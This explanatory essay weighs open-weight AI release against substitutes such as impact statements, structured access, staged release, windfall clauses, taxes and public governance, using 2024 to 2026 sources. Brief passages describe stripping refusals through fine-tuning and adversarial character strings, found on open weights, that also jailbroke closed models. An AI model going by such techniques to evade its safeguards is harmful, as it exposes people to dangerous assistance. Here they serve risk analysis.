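# Alternatives to open-sourcing AI models: impact statements, reporting to regulators, windfall clauses and taxes

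## What publishing model weights gives to outsiders

Open-sourcing an AI model means publishing it so that anyone can download it, run it on their own computers and change it. Programmers have shared software on similar terms for decades. Supporters of open-sourcing AI want transparency, so that outsiders can examine a system instead of relying on the company that made it. They also want the gains to spread widely, since people can use a published model without paying its developer or asking permission. But people who would misuse a published model can download it too, and the companies with the strongest models mostly keep them on their own computers and sell access. Researchers and governments have therefore proposed other ways to pursue the same goals: written impact statements, confidential reports to regulators, controlled access for researchers, promises to donate extreme profits, taxes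 on AI, and public shareholdings in AI companies. How well any of these could replace publication depends on what a person who downloads a model gets.

### Weights, fine-tuning and APIs

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that combines them. During training, a computer feeds the model enormous amounts of text, compares its prediction of each next word with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It produces a set of files, which can be copied cheaply.

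To run the model, a program splits the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns them into numbers and multiplies these by the weights in layer after layer to get a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At two bytes each, the weights fill 5.6 terabytes. Storing them less precisely, at half a byte each, reduces this to 1.4 terabytes, which is still far too much for a home computer, according to 问舟's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026). The chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) tested the previous version, Kimi K3, on eight of its data-centre processors. Many open-weight models are much smaller,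 and some fit on a phone.

Fine-tuning is further training that starts from finished weights. The user collects examples of the behaviour they want, such as a few thousand medical notes in the style a hospital prefers, and repeats the cycle of guessing, comparing and adjusting on those examples alone. The model already handles language, so this takes a small fraction of the original computing power. Developers also use further training on a larger scale to make new products. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more of this later training, across hundreds of subject areas.

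Most people never handle a model's weights. They use the model through an application or an API, which lets their software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through an API on 23 October 2026, twelve days before it published the weights. The price was $2 per million tokens sent and $10 per million received, according to the software developer Willison (2026) in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. API customers can build products on a model and can sometimes fine-tune it, as Bengio and colleagues note of OpenAI's GPT-5, but the developer keeps the fine-tuned copy. The developer can also log, filter or refuse requests, close an account, raise the price or retire the model. Someone who runs downloaded weights is not subject to these controls but has to provide the computers.

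### Open-weight and open-source

Many writers call any downloadable model open-source. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) uses the term in this broad way, without precise requirements about licences. A stricter usage has since become common. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) applied "open weights" to models whose trained weights anyone can download and run, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi. Lambert kept "open source" for releases that add the training data and code, so that others can replicate the work. OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, meet this stricter definition. NVIDIA's Nemotron models fall in between, because the company releases much but not all of the training data.

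Few of the best-known releases are open source by the stricter standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, asks for. Some releases also have restrictive licences, including Meta's Llama models, which come without training code as well.

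Someone who has only a model's weights can run and alter the model but cannot retrain it from scratch. They also cannot search the training data for copyrighted books, private records or answers to the tests on which the developer reports the model's scores.

### What a download provides

Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders inspect it more closely. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that some research needs the weights themselves. The clearest case is interpretability research, which tries to work out what the numbers inside a model do, because an ordinary API returns only the model's output. Outside auditors can also compare a developer's claims with the model's behaviour, and testers acting as attackers can use the same tools that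 real attackers would.

People who download a model's weights can also modify the model. They can fine-tune it for a language or profession that the developer has no commercial reason to serve. But they can also remove its refusals of dangerous requests, which is one of the main arguments against release.

Published weights also let a law firm or clinic run the model on its own machines, without sending client files or patient records to another company. The model doesn't need an internet connection.

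Publishing weights lowers prices, though the effect is easy to overstate. Anyone with suitable hardware can offer a published model to customers, so the developer has to compete with other hosts. Mozilla reported in September 2026 that the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed model and trailed it by three points on a capability index. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro API launched at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But closed models can be cheap too. Willison noted that OpenAI's price for GPT-6.1 Sol, whose weights are not public, was the same as Moonshot's.

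Finally, anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it without the developer. NVIDIA runs a trial service for Kimi K3 on its own site, and Huawei has announced support for running K3.1 Pro on its chips. Both models would keep working if Moonshot, their developer, closed.

### Three kinds of transparency

People who ask for transparency may want to know what a model can do and how it works inside. They may also want to know about the company's conduct, such as what data it gathered, which tests it ran and what it did about the results. Or they may want to know how the model affects society, including who uses it, for what, and with what benefit or harm. Published weights help outsiders answer some of these questions much more than others.

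Publishing weights does most to help outsiders learn about the model itself. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it reported that it had fine-tuned versions for harmful purposes and that these had stayed below its thresholds for high capability. Because the weights are public, a sceptic with enough computing power can run a similar experiment to check the result. Access allows many more people to look for flaws, though, as Bengio and colleagues caution, it does not guarantee that anyone will find a given one.

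Published weights reveal little about the company's conduct. Anyone can download all 2.8 trillion weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3, yet NVIDIA's description of the model lists the size of the training data and the methods of collecting and labelling it as "Undisclosed". The weights contain traces of the data but no usable record of where it came from, and no record at all of safety tests that Moonshot ran or decided to skip. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found the whole industry opaque about how companies acquire data, what safety and security practices they follow, how they test models before release, and what happens after release. Publishing weights does not require a developer to disclose any of this.

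Publishing a model's weights can even reduce what anyone knows about its effects on society. Tse and colleagues observe that once the weights are out, developers cannot monitor how people use the model, spot patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. For example, a company that serves a model through an API can put a hidden mark in each picture or text so that others can recognise it later. Someone running a private copy can leave the mark out, and then nobody can readily count how much of the material in circulation came from that model. An API provider can also keep detailed records of use, although the public sees them only if the company publishes them or a law compels it to.

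### Three kinds of distribution

"Distribution" is equally ambiguous, since it can refer to who uses the technology, who controls it, or who receives the money it earns.

Publishing a model's weights most directly gives outsiders the ability to use it. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis of its disease with no mobile signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. An API would not work there. The benefit is less direct with the largest models, since a farmer or a village school cannot run K3.1 Pro and must rent access from someone who can, though they may have a choice of providers.

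Publishing a model's weights gives outsiders control over their own copies, but not over what the developer does next. In August 2026 Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first model in its top "Max" line to be released this way, according to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that three months later the company launched the successor, Qwen4-Max, without publishing its weights. People who had downloaded the older model could still run and alter it, but they had no say in the decision about the new one. People who want a say in development itself need more than access to the weights. A public consortium in Switzerland got that say by training a national model on public supercomputers, and then released the weights, data and code.

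Permission to use a model free of charge saves its users the cost of a subscription, and competition between hosts can lower prices for everyone else. It gives nobody a share of the developer's earnings, including people who lose work to the model, such as translators. The licence for Kimi K3 protects some of those earnings. Moonshot AI lets anyone run, modify and sell the model, but a business that hosts it for other people, and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months together with its affiliates, must first reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. Purely internal use is exempt, so a hospital that runs Kimi K3 only for its own staff owes Moonshot nothing.

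### Why nobody can reverse a release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot delete the copies other people have downloaded. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, where Moonshot and many other developers post their models, can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues consider removal a real barrier for casual users, who may not find another source. It does not stop a determined person, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep them, pass them on or post them elsewhere.

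Publishing weights also makes flaws harder to fix. If a developer finds a dangerous flaw in a model that it serves through an API, it can replace the model for every customer at once. If the weights are published, it can only offer a corrected version and hope that people switch. Seger and colleagues add that those who want to exploit the flaw have good reason to keep the old version. A licence helps little, because it binds only people who respect it or whom a court can reach.

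A company can publish a closed model at any later date, but it cannot close a model that it has published, so it has to take precautions before release. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot removed material about hacking from K3.1 Pro's training data before publishing the weights. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering harmful examples out of the training data resisted malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though filtering may also remove some useful abilities. Developers can also give auditors full access before release, or release a model in stages to larger and larger groups.

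Users can benefit from the permanence of published weights. Alibaba cannot take Qwen3.8-Max away from people who already have it, whereas a customer who builds a business on an API depends on the provider's willingness to keep offering access.

### Open and closed models in December 2026

How much outsiders gain from downloading a model also depends on how good the published models are. In December 2026 the best of them are Chinese, and they trail the leading closed models by some months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored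 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The gap has fluctuated. By the same method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was 130 days behind in January 2025. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the gap has grown since then only because no better open model has been released.

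Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of the software tasks that models can complete. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of seventeen benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the larger figure may be closer to the truth. K3.1 Pro's position also varies between rankings. Another Artificial Analysis index placed it second in October, behind Claude Opus 5.5. A leaderboard based on real users' sessions, which 问舟 reported in November, ranked it first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall.

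All these comparisons use models available to the public. Raschka notes that companies' unreleased models may have reached the same scores earlier, in which case the true gap is larger.

The best Chinese models may not stay open. Alibaba said that Qwen4-Max outperformed K3.1 Pro on coding tests, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), although Qwen4-Max came first on only four of the sixteen benchmarks that Alibaba published. The company plans to release the weights of smaller Qwen4 models but has announced no such plan for the largest.

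## The case that nothing replaces published weights

People who favour release argue that every alternative lets a company or an authority decide who may use the model and at what price, whereas nobody can take back a copy that someone has already downloaded. The best-known advocate of this view is Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and now chairs AMI Labs. At a United Nations conference in June 2026, he argued that proprietary AI is too expensive and too centralised for most countries to rely on, as Vaughan-Nichols reported in *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* (2026). Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the online-learning company Coursera, made a related complaint a few years earlier, in a statement quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He said that lobbyists for large companies were exaggerating the danger of AI so that governments would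 require licences for large models, and that some of these companies did not want to compete with open source.

Some supporters of release have money at stake too. In July 2026, 25 companies, including NVIDIA, Meta and IBM, signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which asked the US government not to restrict downloadable models prematurely. The letter compared these models to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). OpenAI, which does, appeared on a longer list that Microsoft posted, according to Fortune (2026).

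Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) make the case more carefully in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They trace the benefits and the risks of open models to the same properties, such as users' freedom to customise them and the developer's inability to withdraw them or monitor their use. Supporters of open models therefore doubt that any substitute can keep the benefits without the risks, since a developer that can cut off a criminal can also cut off a critic or a competitor.

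### Research without permission

Anyone with the weights can start an experiment without explaining it to the developer. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of researchers who needed a model without safety filters because they were simulating how people behave on social media, including abuse. Most closed models would have suppressed that output. When a company retires a closed model, nobody can repeat the experiments that used it.

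An impact statement covers only the questions its writers thought to ask. A regulator's power to order tests does not extend to a doctoral student with an unusual hypothesis. A windfall clause or tax could pay for the student's computing time without giving them a model to examine. Controlled access comes closer to replacing published weights, and is enough for some research, but someone still has to approve the application.

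### Data that stays with the user

A firm that runs a model itself can also fine-tune it on confidential records without handing them over. Kapoor and colleagues consider this especially valuable in healthcare and finance, where rules often limit where data may go.

The difference matters most when the developer is in another country. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, Bank of Italy, 2026) notes that Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with state intelligence wherever their servers are. A European bank that sends prompts to Moonshot's API has to take that into account, but it sends Moonshot nothing if it runs the same weights on its own machines.

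A company can describe its data practices in an impact statement, and a regulator can fine it for breaking the rules. Donations or tax revenue could compensate the victims of a leak. But in each case the customer has already sent the data and has to trust the company with it.

Running a model privately has its own drawback. Taboga observes that banks, hospitals and public bodies often want a supplier they can audit and hold liable, and downloaded weights come without one. They can pay another company to host the model, but then they are again sending their data outside the organisation.

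### A supplier that cannot change the terms

Three providers account for roughly 88% of the API use in US companies' working products, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026). Its author works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models, but customers' dependence on providers is a concern even if the figure is inexact. When a provider retires a model, its customers have to adapt their prompts and software to a new one and repeat their tests. A customer with a downloaded copy of the model can put off that work indefinitely.

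A company could use an impact statement to warn customers that it will shut down a model. A regulator could require a notice period, or even order the company to keep the model running, though the order would help little if the company went bankrupt. A promise to donate profits does not affect which products stay on sale, and a tax on use would probably make them more expensive.

Still, a download preserves the model only as it was that day. Taboga points out that a model has no information about events after its training, and that commercial services make up for this with search systems that do not come with the weights. The cost of renting computers to run the model can also rise, even if the model itself stays the same.

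### Rivals who can sell the same model

Competition between hosts pushes the price of using a published model towards the cost of running it. Rivals can also build new products on the weights without paying for the original training. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models cost about $6 million, and training the leading models of 2026 costs far more.

The best-known price shock came with DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. Taboga compares its launch prices, $0.55 per million tokens sent and $2.19 per million received, with those of OpenAI's o1-preview, which cost about 27 times as much at $15 and $60. But DeepSeek's engineering explains much of that difference, and other open models have cost more. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, launched in July 2026 at $3 and $15. Running a standard set of tests on it cost $2,437, 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but nearly four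 times as much as on Grok 4.5, a slightly weaker closed model.

A rival can learn about a model from an impact statement, but still can't sell the model. A competition regulator can block a merger or, in an extreme case, cap a price, but it can create a second seller of the same model only by forcing the developer to share the weights. Taxes on profits and a Windfall Clause, a company's advance promise to donate part of any extreme profits, redistribute profits that competition might have prevented. Customers pay the high price first, and the public gets part of the money back later.

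However, CSET lists the possibility that developers who lose paying customers to open models will invest less in research. Current users would then benefit from low prices, but future users would be worse off.

### Who decides on acceptable use

The developer of a closed model alone decides what the model will refuse to do. Kapoor and colleagues object that, because people increasingly get information through such models, a few companies are deciding questions on which societies disagree. Someone with the weights can change the model's behaviour to suit a different community.

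Governments can also restrict closed models. In June 2026 LeCun condemned a US decision to block foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5, and compared it to banning the printing press (Kitson, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, 2026). In November he accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of exaggerating the dangers of open models to stay in control. Anthropic replied that it had never sought a ban (Faisal, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*, 2026). The quarrel started with a video of Amodei telling the US Congress in 2023 that nobody can monitor or recall a model after its weights are public. LeCun doesn't dispute this, but he regards it as a safeguard against whoever would otherwise monitor and recall models.

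On this view, a regulator only replaces one gatekeeper with another. A company can explain its rules in an impact statement without letting anyone else change them. Pledges and taxes can send money to people a company has excluded, but they don't give them the model.

Governments can restrict open models as well. Australia barred DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025. Such a ban works only on people who obey it and doesn't affect copies in other countries. Seger and colleagues raise a different problem. The decision to publish a model has large consequences, but a company usually makes it alone, and people later harmed by the model's misuse have no say in it.

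### Measured prices, use and savings

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) tried to measure how much money open models save. They used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models and handles just under 1% of the market for running them. On average, closed models processed 80% of the tokens and took more than 95% of the revenue. They cost about six times as much per token as open models but scored only about 10% higher on benchmarks. An MIT Sloan summary reports that open models cost 87% less to run, which would make closed models nearly eight times as expensive.

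Nagle and Yue then looked for cases in which customers had used a closed model although an open one was cheaper and scored better on the benchmarks. Switching would have saved those customers between $104 million and $146 million on OpenRouter in 2025, or 57% to 80% of all spending there. Nagle and Yue scaled this up using three estimates of the whole market's size, from $35.1 billion to $60.4 billion, and found a possible saving of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion a year. Their preferred figure was $24.8 billion.

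The $24.8 billion is money that customers could have saved but did not, though supporters of release sometimes cite it as the value of open models. By the same kind of calculation, people who already used open models saved between $350 million and $1.23 billion. The larger figure also rests on the assumption that only price and benchmark scores matter, so it includes the extra that customers paid for reliability or a trusted supplier. But the data exclude fine-tuned models and privately run copies, so they miss some of the most valuable uses of open weights.

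Customers have since moved away from the leading closed models. Taboga estimated weekly use on OpenRouter at three dates, counting the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI together:

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models of the four companies (trillion tokens) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
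| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four companies' share fell by nearly two thirds in six months, to 23%, even though their traffic almost tripled. Some of the other 77% went to closed models from other companies, and OpenRouter's customers can switch models more easily than most. But Taboga also mentions a start-up, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek's open models to save several million dollars.

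Price alone does not seem to explain which models people choose. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that models priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. People tended to use closed models for high-value tasks and open models for large volumes of cheaper work. The study compared models of different quality, so it cannot show what would happen if one model became cheaper.

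All of these figures come from one marketplace. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that few studies measure the economic impact of advanced open-weight models. It relies instead on research about open-source software, which may be a poor guide to models that cost far more to make and run. The evidence shows that open models can be much cheaper for the same work, but not how much they have lowered the prices of closed ones.

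### Judging a release by the risk it adds

All five arguments would be less persuasive if releasing models caused great harm. Kapoor and colleagues reply that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, not by the total harm people do with open models. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and older software.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" proposes six steps for estimating how much risk open models add. The analyst first names the threat and the likely attackers, then asks how much of this harm occurs without open models and what defences already exist. The analyst next examines the evidence that open models make the harm worse and considers how easily defenders could respond. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions and uncertainties.

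Kapoor and colleagues tried this on two cases and got opposite results. People had long used Photoshop and simple face-swapping tools to make fake sexual images, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them. Open image models still made the problem considerably worse, because users could fine-tune them to depict a particular person, non-experts could then run the result on a laptop or phone, and no developer could block them. Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk low for finding security holes in software, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new models too. They also reviewed seven published analyses of misuse and found six incomplete. They stressed that these six were not necessarily wrong, but were insufficient to prove an added risk.

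The argument shifts the burden of proof, because there is little reason to accept a substitute for publishing a model if withholding it would prevent little harm. Kapoor and colleagues add that comparing open models with closed ones is fair only if the closed models' safeguards work, and users have often got around them.

But their conclusion about hacking is dated. They reached it in February 2024, when Llama 2 was a prominent open model. In 2026 Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data, which would have been pointless if the model could add nothing to an attacker's tools. Kapoor and colleagues said the risk would change as models improved. They also acknowledged that their method cannot identify dangers nobody has thought of and does not weigh the added risk against the benefits.

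Bengio and colleagues also note that small increases in risk can add up. If each developer compares its new model only with the best one already public, every release may look acceptable because it goes only slightly further than the last, but the tenth could be far more dangerous than anything available before the first. Developers can avoid this by also comparing each release with a fixed starting point, but the risk is hard to estimate with either comparison.

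### Computing power, data and talent

Even if release is safe, it may do less to spread power than its supporters hope. Seger and colleagues argue that few organisations have the computing power, data and skilled staff to train a leading model, and that publishing the weights provides none of these. They quote Widder and colleagues, who say that the people who build a model from scratch make many of the most important choices about it.

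Seger and colleagues also argue that openness can strengthen the original developer. Outside programmers who improve a published model build on the developer's own design, so the company can easily add the best improvements to its products. It in effect gains unpaid labour and a pool of possible recruits who already know its tools.

Supporters of open models can accept much of this. Kapoor and colleagues agree that open models are unlikely to reduce concentration among chipmakers and cloud companies. Their claim is about the markets where firms use models to make products, which a new firm can now enter without its own model or a contract with a competitor. The unpaid labour of outsiders can also benefit the developer's rivals, who can use any improvement that outsiders publish.

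Share prices are some evidence of who gains and loses. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, shares in two other Chinese developers of open models, Zhipu AI (also known as Z.AI) and MiniMax, fell by 35% and 17%. NVIDIA's fell by less than 5%. Taboga cautions that other news affected prices on the same days, but takes the pattern as a sign that open models move profits around the industry without eliminating them. Companies that sell only a model are much more vulnerable than those with chips, data centres or loyal customers. NVIDIA's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, as cheaper models led people to use more of them. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers within days of announcing K3 because it lacked the computers to serve them.

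So the objection succeeds against the broad claim that openness spreads power over AI, but mostly fails against the narrower claim that it gives users a choice of supplier. The objection also does little to support impact statements or confidential reports as alternatives, because they don't provide computing power either. It supports taxes and public investment more strongly, because a government can spend the money on computing power for people who have none.

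### Arguments that depend on the frontier

Several of the arguments for publishing weights hold for almost any useful model. A clinic that wants to summarise its notes in private may find last year's model good enough. The same goes for a business that wants a tool nobody can withdraw, or a scientist who wants colleagues to be able to repeat an experiment. Small models serve these users better in some respects, because the users can afford to run them.

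Other arguments work only if the published model is close to the best. An open model puts pressure on the price of a leading closed one only when customers see it as a real alternative. Nagle and Yue's estimate of possible savings relies on open models catching up within months. Researchers studying newly emerging abilities need a model that has them, and Seger and colleagues note that smaller models often do not, even after fine-tuning. LeCun's objection to gatekeepers applies most to the strongest models, because a government that denies foreigners the best system gives its own companies an advantage that foreign companies cannot make up by downloading an older model.

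A developer could therefore satisfy the first group, but not the second, by publishing each model a year late. The second group also wants the releases whose added risk is hardest to judge, because nobody has yet seen what people will do with a model more capable than any already public.

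## The case for reaching the same goals by other means

Some people who value openness still think developers should withhold certain models. They argue that most people who ask for published weights really want something else, such as independent checks or cheaper tools, and that companies and governments can often supply these in other ways. Seger and colleagues developed this argument in detail in 2023.

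### The argument step by step

The argument has four parts:

1. Some future models may be too dangerous to publish, at least at first.
2. The benefits of publishing a model are separate goals, such as finding its flaws or spreading control over AI.
3. Companies and governments can pursue each of these goals in another way, with less risk.
4. A developer should therefore decide which goals it has before it decides how to release a model.

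Seger and colleagues accepted that publishing models had mostly done more good than harm. They worried about future models that would match people at a wide range of mental work and might help someone build a biological weapon or shut down a power grid. They did not say that any 2023 model was too dangerous to publish.

Supporters of release reply that publishing ordinary software usually helps defenders more than attackers, because more people look for flaws and fix them. Seger and colleagues doubt that this holds for advanced AI. Programmers can usually fix a software flaw completely and send the fix to users automatically, but AI developers may not know what inside a model causes a fault, and their attempts to correct it often only partly succeed. Users who mean no harm may also keep the old version, because safety updates tend to remove abilities. Seger and colleagues call their conclusion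 tentative, because the balance between attack and defence varies by model and use.

Attackers can also use open models to find weaknesses in closed ones. In 2023 researchers used the weights of open models, including Meta's Llama 2, to find strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The strings also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

The claim that the benefits are separate goals is easier to dispute. Once a developer publishes weights, the benefits no longer depend on its goodwill, whereas the substitutes need auditors, funders and regulators to keep doing their part for years. A developer that starts by naming its goals may also miss unforeseen uses, which are one of the main benefits people hope to get from open models.

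### A substitute for each goal

Seger and colleagues sort the benefits of publishing models into outside evaluation, faster progress and wider control over AI. They divide progress into new applications, safety research and more capable models, because publication helps with these to different degrees.

| Goal | Proposed substitutes |
|---|---|
| Finding flaws in a model | Special access for independent auditors and testers; release in stages; rewards for members of the public who report safety problems |
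| Building new applications | Plugins that the developer or an auditor reviews first; downloads for vetted companies |
| Safety research | Research APIs; an independent body that decides who gets access; large prizes; a fixed share of profits or staff time |
| More capable models | Partnerships with trusted organisations; prizes for major discoveries |
| Wider control over AI | Citizens' assemblies; democratically chosen company boards; government regulation |

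Letting vetted recipients download the weights is the alternative closest to open publication. The developer would check each applicant's plans, past activities and funding, keep a record, and, where possible, put a unique fingerprint on each copy.

Rewards for reporting problems were among the few substitutes in the table that had already been tried. OpenAI invited the public to find failures in ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 submissions, for prizes of $20,000 in API credit. Few revealed anything its own testers had missed, although OpenAI learned which attacks were most common. The internal testers may have been thorough, or outsiders may be unable to find much more through an ordinary chat window. Seger and colleagues say it is still unclear how much the lack of deeper access limits outside testers.

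The proposals for wider control apply to the company instead of the model. A citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lot to represent the population, could advise on whether to publish a model. A stronger proposal would give a "golden share", a single share that can outvote all the others, to a trust run by a committee representing the public. Meta has organised a nearly worldwide public consultation on difficult policy questions, and OpenAI has paid for experiments in letting the public help set rules for AI. Neither arrangement lets the public overrule the company, as a golden share would.

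### Four kinds of democratisation

Companies that publish models often say they are democratising AI. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found that people use the phrase for four aims, which can conflict.

Democratising development means helping more people design and build AI systems. Publishing weights serves this aim better than it serves the other three. Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-model company Stability AI, defended publication by arguing that only the Vietnamese know what is best for people in Vietnam. But people may also need money, computers and someone to organise the work. More than 1,000 volunteers around the world spent a year building BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. The French government funded the project, and the company Hugging Face coordinated it.

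Democratising use means letting more people use AI or benefit from it. Publishing a model's weights helps, though most people also need a simple application. Some people can benefit without using the model. *Democratising AI* gives the example of a drug-discovery system that could also design poisons. Pharmaceutical researchers could run it under tight control, and anyone who needed the resulting medicines could still get them.

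Democratising profits means sharing the money that AI companies earn. Publishing weights leaves more of this money with users and rival businesses, but Seger and colleagues expect the effect to be limited for the most advanced models. They would add taxes, payments to the people whose work went into the training data, and a Windfall Clause.

Democratising governance means giving more people influence over decisions about AI, including the decision to publish a model. Publishing weights contributes least to this aim. Publication can even conflict with public control, because the public might vote to restrict access. *Democratising AI* therefore gives governance priority. Wider access to models or profits can do good or harm, so the people affected should decide how much of it they want.

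Letting a public assembly decide whether to open a model answers part of the complaint that a few companies decide what everyone may do with AI, but it raises the question of which public should decide. If an assembly in one country votes to keep a model closed, the decision also affects people in other countries, who had no vote. Seger and colleagues mention assemblies that represent the whole world, which would be fairer but much harder to organise and to give any power.

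### What the substitutes do not recover

Seger and colleagues admit that their substitutes may not make up for every loss. Outsiders without the full materials will find fewer bugs and cannot write fixes to send to the developer. Interpretability researchers who need the weights also lose out. In 2023 Seger and colleagues thought this loss was small for the largest models, because the methods of the time could not yet handle them, but that argument weakens as the methods improve.

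Controlled access also lets the developer influence research in less obvious ways. A company with too many applicants may favour people it knows or those whose work suits its business. Even researchers who are free to publish their findings can study only what their permissions allow, and they may not know enough about a new model to tell which permissions to request. Seger and colleagues suggest that an independent body should allocate access, but it would need the power to make companies cooperate.

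Controlled access can also fail to contain a model. *Democratising AI* reports that Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers and others it approved individually. Within about a week someone leaked them, and anyone could download them. In another case, Google researchers described a method for imitating an artist's style but withheld the code because they feared misuse. Eleven days later, someone had reproduced the method on the open model Stable Diffusion and published the result. A leak like LLaMA's leaves the developer with most of the risks of publication, while people who respect the rules still have to apply for access.

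### From Bostrom to structured access

The idea of separating different kinds of openness is older than today's language models. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) judged the short-term effects of more openness mostly good. In the longer term, he thought openness about safety methods and goals would probably help, but he feared that openness about source code, science and perhaps capabilities could make the race between developers so close that the winner could not use any safety method that caused delay or limited performance. A post for the Future of Life Institute describes this as a distinction between strategic information, such as a company's goals and forecasts, and technical information, such as its code and data. A company could publish its strategic information and keep its technical information private.

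According to Chatham House, leading developers still shared most of their work when Bostrom wrote. In 2019 OpenAI was more cautious with its language model GPT-2, publishing smaller versions first so that it could see how people used each one before releasing the next. Meanwhile, it gave research institutions access to study the model's biases and look for ways to detect its output. OpenAI eventually published the full model. It could have stopped at any stage, but it could not have withdrawn the versions already released. The staged release that Seger and colleagues recommend avoids this problem by keeping each version behind an API.

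In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) explains why holding back part of a model often fails. Microsoft researchers published the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it for any purpose. Shevlane concludes that releasing enough information for the good uses also releases enough for the bad ones.

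Shevlane's solution is for developers to let people use a model without giving them a file they can copy. This requires two sets of controls. The first governs who uses the model and for what. For example, a company that doesn't want its language model to diagnose illnesses can turn away customers who plan to use it for that, without removing medical text from the training data. The second stops users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape these limits. OpenAI's GPT-3, which customers reached through an API, was an early example of this approach, although OpenAI also had commercial reasons for the arrangement.

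Critics object that structured access gives technology companies too much power. Shevlane replies that the company running a model need not decide who may use it. It could hand those decisions to an outside organisation, or a government could regulate them. This would reduce the company's power, but it would not satisfy people who also distrust governments.

### Company promises or legal duties

People who favour substitutes disagree about whether they can trust developers to provide them. Some rely mainly on developers' own commitments. A company can adopt a new test within days of discovering a danger and drop it when a better one appears, whereas a legislature may take years to do either. Tse and colleagues take this approach in their framework for managing the risks of open models. Some of them work for Z.AI and know which precautions are practical, and they expect to revise their list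 of risks as the evidence changes.

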